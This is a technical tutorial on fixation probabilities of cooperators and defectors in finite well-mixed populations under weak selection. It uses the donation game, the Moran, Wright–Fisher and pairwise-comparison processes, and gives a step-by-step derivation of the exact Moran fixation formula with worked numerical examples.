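# Fixation Probabilities of Cooperators and Defectors in a Well-Mixed Population under Weak Selection

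## Cooperators, defectors and the probability of taking over a population

In evolutionary game theory, individuals follow fixed strategies, play a game with one another, and reproduce at rates that depend on their payoffs. The fixation probability of a strategy is the chance that the descendants of a single individual using it eventually make up the whole population. We write ρ_C for the fixation probability of one cooperator in a population of defectors, and ρ_D for that of one defector in a population of cooperators. Both depend on the game, the population size N, how strongly payoffs affect reproduction, and the update rule, which determines who reproduces and who dies at each step.

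Traulsen and Hauert (2009) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that a strategy may reproduce genetically, passing from parent to offspring, or through imitation, when individuals copy others who are doing well. Here, the words "birth", "death" and "offspring" apply to both cases.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a situation in which cooperation benefits everyone and defection benefits the individual. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R (the reward). If both defect, each earns P (the punishment). If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector earns T (the temptation). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, because T exceeds R against a cooperator and P exceeds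 S against a defector. But if both defect, each earns P, which is less than the R each would have earned if both had cooperated.

The simplest case is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Each player is donor and recipient at once, so the four payoffs follow from b and c alone. With b = 3 and c = 1 they are:

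| Payoff to the player on the left | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defector | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

The payoffs satisfy 3 > 2 > 0 > −1, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike in most Prisoner's Dilemmas, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains the same amount, c, whatever the partner does (3 − 2 = 1 and 0 − (−1) = 1). In the common numerical version with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the gain is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The constant gain simplifies the algebra, which is one reason researchers often use the donation game to test theories of cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), for example, uses a repeated version of the game in simulated populations of 100, 500 and 1,000.

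### What an infinite population predicts

The traditional model of evolution in such a game assumes an infinitely large population and follows only the fraction x of cooperators. In this model, a strategy becomes more common when its average payoff exceeds the average of the whole population, and rarer when it falls short. For two strategies with average payoffs π_C and π_D, this rule is the replicator equation:

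dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

In the donation game everyone meets a cooperator with probability x, so a defector earns bx on average and a cooperator earns bx − c. Cooperators earn c less than defectors at every value of x, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x). This is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. With c = 1, a population that is 99 per cent cooperators falls to about 40 per cent after five units of time and to under half a per cent after ten.

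The benefit b drops out of the replicator equation for this game, so a gift worth 3 and a gift worth 300 lead to the same decline in cooperators. The selection intensity w, which sets how much game payoffs affect reproduction, has no influence on the outcome either. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues point out in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that w cancels out of the deterministic dynamics and becomes crucial only when the population is finite. The replicator equation also gives a lone cooperator zero chance of taking over in every case.

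### Why a finite population needs probabilities

Real populations are finite, and an individual with a good strategy can die before it reproduces. Chance has a large effect even when selection favors the mutant. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, recovers the classical result that an advantageous mutant in a very large population survives with probability about twice its selective advantage, so a mutant with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100.

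Chance can also carry the worse type to fixation. The clearest illustration comes from constant selection, where a mutant has the same relative fitness r however common it is. (Fitness here means the rate of reproduction, and the residents have fitness 1.) In the Moran process, an update rule with one birth, chosen in proportion to fitness, and one random death per step, Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, give the mutant's fixation probability in a form equivalent to

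ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

A mutant that reproduces 1 per cent less than the residents (r = 0.99) takes over a population of 10 with probability 0.0955, but a population of 1,000 with a probability of only about four in ten million. The disadvantage barely matters in the small population but makes takeover almost impossible in the large one, so a model that leaves out the population size N cannot represent this difference.

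The calculations for cooperators and defectors assume a well-mixed population, in which every pair of individuals is equally likely to interact and every individual is equally likely to be replaced by another's offspring. Neighbours, families and groups play no role, so the number of cooperators, from 0 to the population size N, describes the population completely. Without mutation, offspring always have their parent's type, so the population can never leave the states with 0 or N cooperators. These are called absorbing states.

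Every mixed population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. Allen and Tarnita (2012) prove this in *Measures of success in a class of evolutionary models* for a broad class of models that includes the Moran process. Their argument starts from the fact that any individual can become the ancestor of the whole population through some finite sequence of births and deaths. Such a sequence has a positive probability, however small, and there is unlimited time for one to occur, so the probability that the population is still mixed approaches zero.

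Starting from a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors, cooperators take over with probability ρ_C or die out with probability 1 − ρ_C. ρ_D is the probability that defectors take over starting from one defector and N − 1 cooperators. Because the starting points differ, ρ_C and ρ_D need not add up to 1, and both are usually small unless the population is very small.

### The neutral benchmark

The natural benchmark for ρ_C is the fixation probability of a neutral mutant, one whose type makes no difference to reproduction. This probability is 1/N, which follows from symmetry. Suppose each of the N individuals has its own label, which its offspring inherit. By the reasoning about absorbing states, only one label remains in the end, so exactly one of the original individuals becomes the ancestor of the whole population. No individual has an advantage in fitness or position, so each has the same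 chance, 1/N, of being that ancestor. For N = 10, the benchmark is 0.1. If i individuals carry the neutral type at the start, the type's fixation probability is i/N. Kimura's formula gives 1/(2N) for a single mutant because it counts genes in organisms that carry two copies of each, so N individuals carry 2N copies.

The argument assumes that all individuals are equally placed, which is always true in a well-mixed population but may not be in others. Allen and Tarnita consider a star, in which one central individual is linked to all the others and the others are linked only to the centre. In a star of nine individuals with equal fitness, the central individual is replaced in 8 out of 9 steps on average, and each outer individual in 1 out of 72. An individual's chance of taking over the population therefore depends on its position. The value 1/N holds only as an average over positions. *The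 mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) uses it in this sense for a neutral cooperator placed at random in a structured population.

The benchmark also applies to the rate of replacement. If each birth produces a mutant with a small probability u, then N births produce Nu mutants on average, and a fraction ρ of these take over. Replacements therefore occur at a rate of Nuρ per N births. For neutral mutants, ρ = 1/N, so this rate is u whatever the population size. A type replaces the residents faster than neutral drift would if its ρ is above 1/N, and more slowly if it is below.

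Comparing a game with this benchmark can reveal effects that the replicator equation misses. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) analyses a game in which anyone who meets an A player earns 3 and anyone who meets a B player earns 1. This is a donation game with b = 2 and no cost, plus a basic payoff of 1. In an infinite population the two types earn the same, so their frequencies do not change. In a finite one, the fixation probability is 1/(2N) for A and 3/(2N) for B, or 0.05 and 0.15 when N = 10. Donors are at a disadvantage because they cannot receive their own donations.

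### From constant selection to games

Population geneticists studied fixation long before anyone applied it to games. Kimura credits R. A. Fisher with the first quantitative treatment, in 1922. J. B. S. Haldane in 1927, Fisher again in 1930 and Sewall Wright in 1931 obtained formulas for mutants under constant selection. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* summarises their reasoning: copies of a rare mutant multiply almost independently of one another, as in a branching family tree. Kimura's general formula, published in 1957 and extended in 1962, treats a gene's frequency as drifting continuously. Patrick Moran introduced his one-birth, one-death model in 1958, and McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, date its exact fixation formula to 1959. In a game, however, fitness changes with the mix of strategies. Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki,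 Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg first put game payoffs into the Moran process in 2004, mainly to study the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that one player of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, can replace unconditional defectors with a probability above 1/N when the population is neither very small nor very large.

### Three tests of what selection favours

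The phrase "selection favours cooperation" may refer to any of three comparisons:

- ρ_C > 1/N: selection favours cooperators replacing defectors.
- ρ_D < 1/N: selection opposes defectors replacing cooperators.
- ρ_C > ρ_D: selection favours cooperators over defectors.

Terminology varies between papers. *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse* (2014) calls ρ_C > 1/N the "emergence" of cooperation and ρ_D < 1/N its "stabilization". *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) treats the comparison of ρ_C with 1/N as the absolute measure of success and the comparison with ρ_D as the relative one.

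The relative measure has a concrete interpretation when mutations are rare. Suppose one type takes over or dies out well before the next mutant appears, and mutation is equally likely in both directions. A population of defectors then turns into a population of cooperators at a rate proportional to ρ_C, and the reverse change happens at a rate proportional to ρ_D. In the long run the two kinds of change must balance, so the share of time that the population spends in the all-cooperator state approaches ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D). *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) gives this limit for a much wider class of models. In the game with the free gift, the population would consist entirely of type A for a quarter of the time.

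In general games the three tests can disagree. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which A earns 2.9 against A and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against B. The best reply to each strategy is that same strategy, so a lone mutant of either type starts at a disadvantage in all but the smallest populations. With N = 5, A takes over with probability 0.191 and B with probability 0.169. Both are below 1/N = 0.2, so selection opposes either replacement, but it still favours A over B. Selection can also favour both replacements. If A earns 1.9 against A and 1.1 against B, while B earns 2 against A and 1 against B, both fixation probabilities exceed 1/N for every population size from 30 to 649.

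The two tests give different weight to the four payoffs. When selection is weak and the population large, Sample and Allen find that ρ_C > 1/N requires R + 2S > T + 2P, while ρ_C > ρ_D requires only R + S > T + P. S and P, the payoffs earned against defectors, count double in the comparison with 1/N because a cooperator's descendants must get through a period when nearly everyone they meet is a defector, and S and P matter most then.

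In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the tests favor defection. Taylor and colleagues prove that in the Moran process ρ_C < 1/N < ρ_D at every population size if T > S, P > S and T > R, and all three inequalities hold in any Prisoner's Dilemma. They set fitness equal to payoff, which would not work for the donation game, where S = −1 is negative. The theorem still applies if the same background fitness is added to everyone to make all fitnesses positive, because it depends only on the order of the payoffs. It does not require R > P, so the result holds whether or not mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. With b = 3, c = 1 and N = 10, the theorem shows that ρ_C < 0.1 < ρ_D, but not how far each probability is from 0.1, which depends on w.

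## Setting up the calculation: payoffs, fitness and the update rule

To calculate how much ρ_C and ρ_D differ from 1/N, we need to know the payoff of each type in a mixed population, how payoffs affect reproduction, and the rule for births and deaths. In the worked example, we keep b = 3, c = 1 and N = 10, and set the selection intensity to w = 0.01.

### Average payoffs and the payoff deficit

Suppose that i of the N individuals cooperate and that everyone plays one game with everyone else. Nobody plays against themselves, so each individual has N − 1 partners. A defector has i cooperators among its partners, but a cooperator has only i − 1, because it is not its own partner. Each cooperating partner provides b, and a cooperator pays c in every game. The average payoffs per game are therefore

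π_C = b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

π_D = bi/(N − 1)

The same formulas give the expected payoff from a single game with a random partner, which is how Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2016) interpret them in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*. Individuals who play only a few games may earn more or less than this by chance. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) remove this variation in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* by assuming that each individual has a very large number of interactions.

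Subtracting π_C from π_D gives the payoff deficit, the amount by which a cooperator's average payoff falls below a defector's in the same population:

Δ = π_D − π_C = c + b/(N − 1)

The payoff difference Δ does not depend on the number of cooperators i. It includes the cost c because only cooperators incur it, and the term b/(N − 1) because a defector has one more cooperator among its partners than a cooperator does. In the worked example, Δ = 1 + 3/9 = 4/3.

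| Cooperators in the population | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | Deficit Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| 9 | 5/3 | 3 | 4/3 |

Both types earn more as cooperators become more common, but the gap between them stays the same.

In most games the gap changes with i. For general payoffs R, S, T and P, Traulsen and Hauert write the difference as a straight line, π_C − π_D = ui + v, with

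u = (R − S − T + P)/(N − 1)

v = (NS − NP − R + P)/(N − 1)

In the donation game u = 0 and v = −Δ, so the gain from defecting is constant, a property game theorists call "equal gains from switching". With the common Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, u = −1/9 when N = 10, and the cooperators' deficit grows from 1.44 with one cooperator to 2.33 with nine.

The formula for Δ assumes that individuals do not play against themselves. If they did, everyone would have the same N partners, i of them cooperators. The payoffs would be bi/N − c for a cooperator and bi/N for a defector, so the deficit would be c. In the worked example, it would fall from 4/3 to 1.

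### From payoff to fitness

Because payoffs can be negative, models first convert them into positive fitness values. Update rules that use fitness depend only on relative fitness, so multiplying everyone's fitness by the same factor does not affect the outcome.

The traditional conversion is linear:

f = 1 − w + wπ

This is a weighted average of a background fitness of 1 and the game payoff. Nowak and colleagues used it when they brought games into the Moran process. At w = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and selection is neutral, while at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. The background term stands for everything else that affects reproduction. In *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) argue for taking small values of w seriously because a game is usually only one of many influences on an individual's fitness.

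The linear map requires every fitness to be positive. In the donation game the lowest average payoff is −c, earned by a lone cooperator, so w must be less than 1/(1 + c). With c = 1, the limit is w = 0.5, and 0.01 is well below this limit. At w = 0.01 a lone cooperator has fitness 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98, and each of the nine defectors has fitness 0.99 + 0.01/3 = 0.9933.

The exponential map

f = exp(wπ)

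is positive for every payoff and every w. It has a natural biological reading if we treat payoff as a growth rate, which may be negative, and fitness as the resulting number of offspring, which may not. Both maps remain in use. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, use the linear one and restrict the selection intensity to keep fitness positive, while *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* uses the exponential one.

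To compare the maps, consider the ratio of a defector's fitness to a cooperator's. Under the linear map it is

f_D/f_C = 1 + wΔ/(1 − w + wπ_C)

The denominator is close to 1 when w is small, so the ratio is 1 + wΔ plus terms of order w². Under the exponential map it is

f_D/f_C = exp(wΔ) = 1 + wΔ + (wΔ)²/2 + …

To first order in w, the linear map gives a fitness of 1 + wπ − w and the exponential map gives 1 + wπ. The extra −w is the same for every individual, so it cancels when we take the ratio of two fitnesses, and the two maps give the same ratio to first order.

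| Defector's fitness divided by cooperator's | Linear map, 1 cooperator | Linear map, 9 cooperators | Exponential map, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.01 | 1.0136 | 1.0132 | 1.0134 |
| w = 0.4 | 3.67 | 1.42 | 1.70 |

The choice of map makes little difference at w = 0.01. The linear map still permits w = 0.4, but at that value it gives a lone cooperator a fitness of only 0.2 and makes a defector's relative advantage more than twice as large as under the exponential map.

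The agreement extends to other maps. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, consider any increasing function f(wπ) with f(0) = 1 in the Moran process. They find that the first-order effect of selection on the fixation probability depends only on the function's slope at zero, which one can absorb into w. The second-order effect also depends on the curvature. The slope must be nonzero. For example, the map f = 1 + w³π³ satisfies their other conditions, but selection first affects the fixation probability at order w³. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) extends the equivalence to fixation times, again up to a constant factor.

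The linear map is convenient for weak selection because the fitness function needs no expansion and w is simply the share of fitness that comes from the game. It also connects directly to results in which fitness equals payoff, such as the examples from Taylor and colleagues. The exponential map is better suited to strong selection and to games with large negative payoffs. It also simplifies exact calculations, which involve products of fitness ratios. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* that the exponential map turns these products into sums of payoff differences. In the donation game, every ratio has the same value, exp(wΔ).

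Giving everyone the same bonus payoff has no effect under the exponential map, because it multiplies all fitnesses by the same factor. Under the linear map, it shrinks the relative differences in fitness. Adding 10 to every payoff in the worked example reduces a defector's relative advantage over a lone cooperator from 1.36 to 1.23 per cent. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* proves that the exponential form is the only continuous, non-decreasing map for which such a bonus never changes anyone's chance of reproducing. Whether a model should have this property depends on the application. For example, if the bonus is extra food for animals that had very little, it may well make the game less important to their survival.

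### The Moran process

Each Moran step has one birth, in proportion to fitness, and one random death. The number of cooperators rises by one if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and falls by one if a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies. The probabilities are

T⁺(i) = [i f_C / (i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × (N − i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(N − i) f_D / (i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × i/N

The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the parent is of the required type, and the final factor is the probability that the dying individual is of the other type. If the parent and the dying individual have the same type, i does not change.

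In the worked example with one cooperator, the total fitness under the linear map is 0.98 + 9 × 0.9933 = 9.92. The cooperator reproduces and replaces a defector with probability (0.98/9.92) × 0.9 = 0.0889. A defector reproduces and replaces the cooperator with probability (8.94/9.92) × 0.1 = 0.0901. Without selection, both probabilities would be 0.09. The population's composition does not change in the remaining 82 per cent of steps.

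The ratio T⁻/T⁺ simplifies to f_D/f_C because all the other factors cancel, and the exact fixation probability depends only on this ratio. The formulas above allow the offspring to replace its own parent. Excluding the parent from the random death would change N to N − 1 in the final factor of both T⁺ and T⁻, which leaves their ratio, and therefore the fixation probability, unchanged.

The Moran process suits populations with overlapping generations, in which individuals reproduce and die one at a time. It can also represent imitation, but Foster and colleagues argue that it is less suitable for deliberate choices, because the person who changes strategy cannot refuse the change. This matters most in populations whose members differ, where a strategy that benefits one person may harm another who adopts it.

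### The Wright–Fisher process

The Wright–Fisher process replaces all N individuals at once. Each member of the new generation is a cooperator with probability

p(i) = i f_C / (i f_C + (N − i) f_D)

and the N draws are independent. The number of cooperators in the next generation therefore follows a binomial distribution:

Probability of moving from i to j = [N! / (j!(N − j)!)] × p(i)^j × (1 − p(i))^(N − j)

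In Traulsen and Hauert's biological interpretation of this formula, every individual produces a very large number of offspring in proportion to its fitness, and a random sample of N of them survives. The bracketed term in the Moran formula for T⁺ is the same p(i), so the two processes select parents in the same way. They differ in how many births occur before the payoffs change.

For one cooperator in the worked example, p = 0.98/9.92 = 0.0988. Cooperators disappear in one generation with probability (1 − 0.0988)^10 = 0.353, compared with 0.349 under neutrality. The next generation contains exactly one cooperator with probability 0.387 and two or more with probability 0.259. The single cooperator could become the parent of the entire next generation, with probability about nine in a hundred billion. Because i can change by more than one in a generation, an exact formula is much harder to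 find than in the Moran process, where i can change by at most one per step.

*Evolutionary game dynamics in a Wright-Fisher process* (Imhof and Nowak, 2006) introduced the version of the Wright–Fisher process in which fitness comes from a game. The process suits species with discrete generations, such as annual plants or insects whose adults all die before their offspring mature. A Wright–Fisher step involves N births and a Moran step only one, so about N Moran steps count as one generation when comparing the speed of the two processes.

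### Pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison describes imitation directly. In each step, two random individuals meet, one as a learner and the other as a model. The learner copies the model's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference between their payoffs. The most common choice for this probability is the Fermi function, which comes from statistical physics:

Probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[−w(π_model − π_learner)])

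If the two payoffs are equal, the learner copies with probability 1/2. This probability approaches 1 when the model's payoff is much higher than the learner's, and 0 when it is much lower. The rule uses payoffs directly, so it works with negative payoffs and needs no separate function to convert payoffs into fitness.

The number of cooperators changes only when a cooperator and a defector meet. Because the payoff difference in the donation game is always Δ, the probabilities are

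T⁺(i) = [i(N − i)/N²] × 1/(1 + exp(wΔ))

T⁻(i) = [i(N − i)/N²] × 1/(1 + exp(−wΔ))

In the worked example, a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.4967, and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.5033. With one cooperator present, T⁺ is 0.0447 and T⁻ is 0.0453. Both are about half the corresponding Moran values, since the learner keeps its strategy in about half of all meetings. But the ratio between T⁺ and T⁻ is exp(wΔ), exactly as in the Moran process with exponential fitness. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (Wu, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) proves that only exponential fitness gives this match with a rule based on payoff differences for every game and every selection intensity.

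Learners sometimes make the error of copying someone who is doing worse. If they copied only people with higher payoffs, no defector in the donation game would ever become a cooperator, and ρ_C would be 0 however small the payoff differences were. The Fermi rule approaches this extreme when w is very large. When w is small, errors are almost as common as improvements, which may be realistic when people can observe one another's success only roughly.

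### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count a player among its own partners. This often happens when a formula correctly divides by N − 1 but uses i instead of i − 1 for the number of cooperators a cooperator meets, which makes the deficit c. Checking the extremes reveals the error, because a lone cooperator must earn exactly −c and a lone defector exactly b. In the worked example, the faulty formula gives a lone cooperator −2/3 instead of −1. The error in Δ shrinks from 25 per cent at N = 10 to 3 per cent at N = 100, but it can still matter in a large population. If cooperation is free (c = 0), including self-play removes the whole deficit at any population size, which would give donors a fixation probability of 1/N in the free-gift game instead of the 1/(2N) that Taylor and colleagues found.

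Mixing total and average payoffs is another source of error. Some papers, including the 2006 and 2007 articles by Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, use each individual's total payoff from N − 1 games. In the worked example, the deficit is then 9 × 4/3 = 12. Either convention is valid, but the same selection intensity has a different meaning in each. As *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes for the Fermi rule, multiplying all payoffs by a constant is equivalent to multiplying the selection intensity by it. When N = 10, an intensity of 0.01 applied to totals is therefore equivalent to 0.09 applied to averages. In the 2006 article's Prisoner's Dilemma, with N = 20, the intensity of 0.01, which the article describes as very weak selection, corresponds to 0.19 for average payoffs.

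Using total payoffs also affects comparisons between populations of different sizes. If the selection intensity stays fixed while N grows, each individual plays more games, so total payoff differences grow and selection becomes stronger at every step. With average payoffs, Δ falls slightly towards c. In a well-mixed population, dividing the intensity by N − 1 when using totals makes the two conventions agree, because everyone has the same number of partners. No single factor can do this on networks where some individuals have many more neighbours than others. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* explains that totals favour well-connected individuals on such networks, and that the two conventions can lead to markedly different outcomes.

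Values of w from different fitness maps are not directly comparable. Some authors write the linear map as 1 + βπ, where β is the selection intensity, instead of 1 − w + wπ. Dividing the second form by 1 − w gives the first, with β = w/(1 − w). For w = 0.01, β is 0.0101, a negligible difference, but w = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and w = 1 has no finite equivalent. For general games, the exponential map cannot be converted exactly to either form.

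Under imitation rules, the first-order effect of payoffs on fixation depends on how much a payoff difference changes the probability of copying relative to its neutral value. Wu, Altrock and colleagues discuss a variant of the Fermi rule in which people are reluctant to switch. The copying probability is 1/(1 + exp(α − x)), where x is the selection intensity times the model's payoff advantage. At α = 2, a learner copies an equally successful model only 12 per cent of the time. Because this neutral probability is lower than in the standard rule (α = 0), the first-order effect is 1.76 times as large, so an intensity of 0.01 acts like 0.0176 in the standard rule.

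Papers that use the same name for a process may define it differently. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes the Moran process as the most popular model of stochastic evolutionary games and gives exponential fitness as an example, whereas Foster and colleagues use the same name with linear fitness. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) also refers to a Moran process, but its players imitate one another according to the Fermi function. It is therefore worth checking the transition probabilities, the fitness map and whether payoffs are totals or averages before comparing numerical results from two papers.

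## Deriving the exact fixation probability in the Moran process

The formula for the exact fixation probability in the Moran process is older than evolutionary game theory. Nowak and colleagues took it from a 1975 textbook on stochastic processes by Samuel Karlin and Howard Taylor, and Traulsen and Hauert derive it in a few lines of algebra.

### Conditioning on the first step

Let φ(i) be the probability that cooperators take over a population that currently has i of them. Then φ(0) = 0, because cooperators cannot return once they have died out, and φ(N) = 1. We want to find ρ_C = φ(1).

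After one Moran step, the population has i + 1 cooperators with probability T⁺(i), i − 1 with probability T⁻(i), and still i otherwise. Fitness depends only on the current number of cooperators, so the history of the population has no effect on what happens next. The chance of takeover from i is therefore the average of the chances from the three possible next states:

φ(i) = T⁻(i) φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] φ(i) + T⁺(i) φ(i + 1)

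This holds for every i from 1 to N − 1. Subtracting φ(i) from both sides and collecting terms gives

T⁺(i) [φ(i + 1) − φ(i)] = T⁻(i) [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

The left side is the probability of gaining a cooperator times the resulting rise in the chance of takeover, and the right side is the probability of losing one times the resulting fall. In the worked example with one cooperator and linear fitness, T⁺ is 0.0889 and T⁻ is 0.0901. A loss is slightly more likely than a gain, so a gain must raise the chance of takeover by slightly more than a loss lowers it.

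The probability of staying at i no longer appears. Steps that leave the composition unchanged delay fixation but do not affect which type reaches it.

### The recursion and the telescoping sum

Let y_i = φ(i) − φ(i − 1) be the amount by which the i-th cooperator raises the chance of takeover. The balance equation then becomes a recursion:

y_{i+1} = γ_i y_i, where γ_i = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)

In the Moran process, γ_i is the defector's fitness divided by the cooperator's, f_D/f_C, when the population has i cooperators. If defectors are fitter for every i, every γ_i exceeds 1, and each additional cooperator raises the probability that cooperators take over by more than the previous one did.

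Since φ(0) = 0, the first difference y_1 is φ(1) itself. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

y_1 = φ(1)

y_2 = γ_1 φ(1)

y_3 = γ_1γ_2 φ(1)

and so on up to y_N = γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1} φ(1). Every difference is now a known multiple of φ(1), so one more equation is enough to find it. That equation comes from adding up all the differences:

y_1 + y_2 + … + y_N = [φ(1) − φ(0)] + [φ(2) − φ(1)] + … + [φ(N) − φ(N − 1)]

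Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope to φ(N) − φ(0) = 1. Replacing each y with its multiple of φ(1) gives

φ(1) × (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}) = 1

and therefore

ρ_C = 1 / (1 + Σ γ_1γ_2⋯γ_k), with the sum running over k from 1 to N − 1.

For example, when N = 3, ρ_C = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2). The ratio γ_1 appears in all N − 1 products and γ_{N−1} in only one, so a cooperator's fitness matters most when cooperators are rare.

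Adding only the first i differences gives the chance of takeover from any starting number:

φ(i) = (1 + Σ γ_1⋯γ_k for k up to i − 1) / (1 + Σ γ_1⋯γ_k for k up to N − 1)

Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, write the same result in terms of the inverse ratio, f_C/f_D. They point out that the fitness values at i = 0 and i = N do not affect the result, which is convenient because the payoff formula for a cooperator gives a meaningless value, −b/(N − 1) − c, when there are no cooperators.

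### The fixation probability of a defector

A single defector among N − 1 cooperators takes over exactly when the cooperators fail to, so ρ_D = 1 − φ(N − 1). This is y_N, the last of the differences, just as ρ_C is the first. Hence

ρ_D = ρ_C × γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}

and the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is

ρ_D/ρ_C = γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}

Each γ appears once in this product, so comparing ρ_C with ρ_D weights every composition of the population equally. Comparing ρ_C with 1/N gives more weight to compositions with few cooperators.

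We can also obtain the ratio by comparing individual histories. When a lone cooperator takes over, the number of cooperators goes from 1 to N − 1, perhaps with many reversals, and then to N. If we reverse the part between 1 and N − 1 and finish with a step to 0, we get a history in which a lone defector takes over. Steps up and down that cancel each other occur equally often in both histories, but the first has one extra step up from each i = 1, …, N − 1, and the second has one extra step down from each. The probability of the second history is therefore that of the first multiplied by T⁻(i)/T⁺(i) for each i, a total factor of γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}. Since every history has such a counterpart, the total probabilities differ by the same factor.

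Another way to find ρ_D is to exchange the roles of the two types and start the recursion from the defector's side. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, present the formula in this form:

ρ_D = 1 / (1 + 1/γ_{N−1} + 1/(γ_{N−1}γ_{N−2}) + … + 1/(γ_{N−1}γ_{N−2}⋯γ_1))

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the earlier expression by the full product gives the same result. The order of the ratios is reversed because a lone defector starts at i = N − 1. Using γ_1 first is an easy mistake, and a test with constant fitness would not reveal it because all the ratios are then equal.

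### Neutral mutants and constant relative fitness

If both types have the same fitness, every γ_i is 1, so the denominator is a sum of N ones and ρ_C = ρ_D = 1/N. A type that starts with i individuals takes over with probability i/N. Traulsen and Hauert note that the same result holds for any process of this kind in which steps up and down are equally likely at every mixed composition.

Now suppose that a mutant has constant relative fitness r and the residents have fitness 1. Every γ_i is 1/r, and the denominator becomes a geometric series:

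1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1) = (1 − 1/r^N) / (1 − 1/r)

The mutant's fixation probability is the reciprocal:

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

This is the constant-selection formula that gave a probability of 0.0955 for r = 0.99 and N = 10. Replacing r with 1/r gives the chance that one individual of the original type takes over a population of mutants, (1 − r)/(1 − r^N). At r = 1 both expressions become 0/0, but their limit is 1/N.

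The formula is easy to check for N = 2. With one individual of each type, the first change in composition decides the outcome, and the mutant reaches fixation with probability r/(1 + r). The formula gives the same result because 1 − 1/r² = (1 − 1/r)(1 + 1/r).

### Exponential fitness in the donation game

With exponential fitness, every γ_i in the donation game equals exp(wΔ). A cooperator therefore has the same fixation probability as a mutant with constant relative fitness r = exp(−wΔ), even though its payoff rises as cooperation spreads. Summing the geometric series gives

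ρ_C = (exp(wΔ) − 1) / (exp(NwΔ) − 1)

ρ_D = (1 − exp(−wΔ)) / (1 − exp(−NwΔ))

and, for a population that starts with i cooperators,

φ(i) = (exp(iwΔ) − 1) / (exp(NwΔ) − 1)

These expressions are exact for any w above zero, even when selection is not weak. At w = 1, with the other values from the worked example unchanged, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0000045 and a lone defector with probability 0.736.

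The ratio of the two probabilities shows how benefit and cost contribute:

ρ_D/ρ_C = exp((N − 1)wΔ) = exp(w[(N − 1)c + b])

The cost appears N − 1 times and the benefit only once. If individuals also play against themselves, the benefit disappears from the ratio. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) allows such self-interaction because it simplifies the analysis. When partners meet at random, its formula for the donation game reduces to ρ_D/ρ_C = exp((N − 1)wc). In the worked example, this ratio is 1.094, compared with 1.127 without self-interaction.

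Cooney and colleagues also give a biological reason for using exponential fitness. If an individual has many interactions and each multiplies its fitness by a factor slightly above or below 1, the combined effect is approximately the exponential of w times its average payoff. Linear fitness is more natural when the effects of separate interactions are additive.

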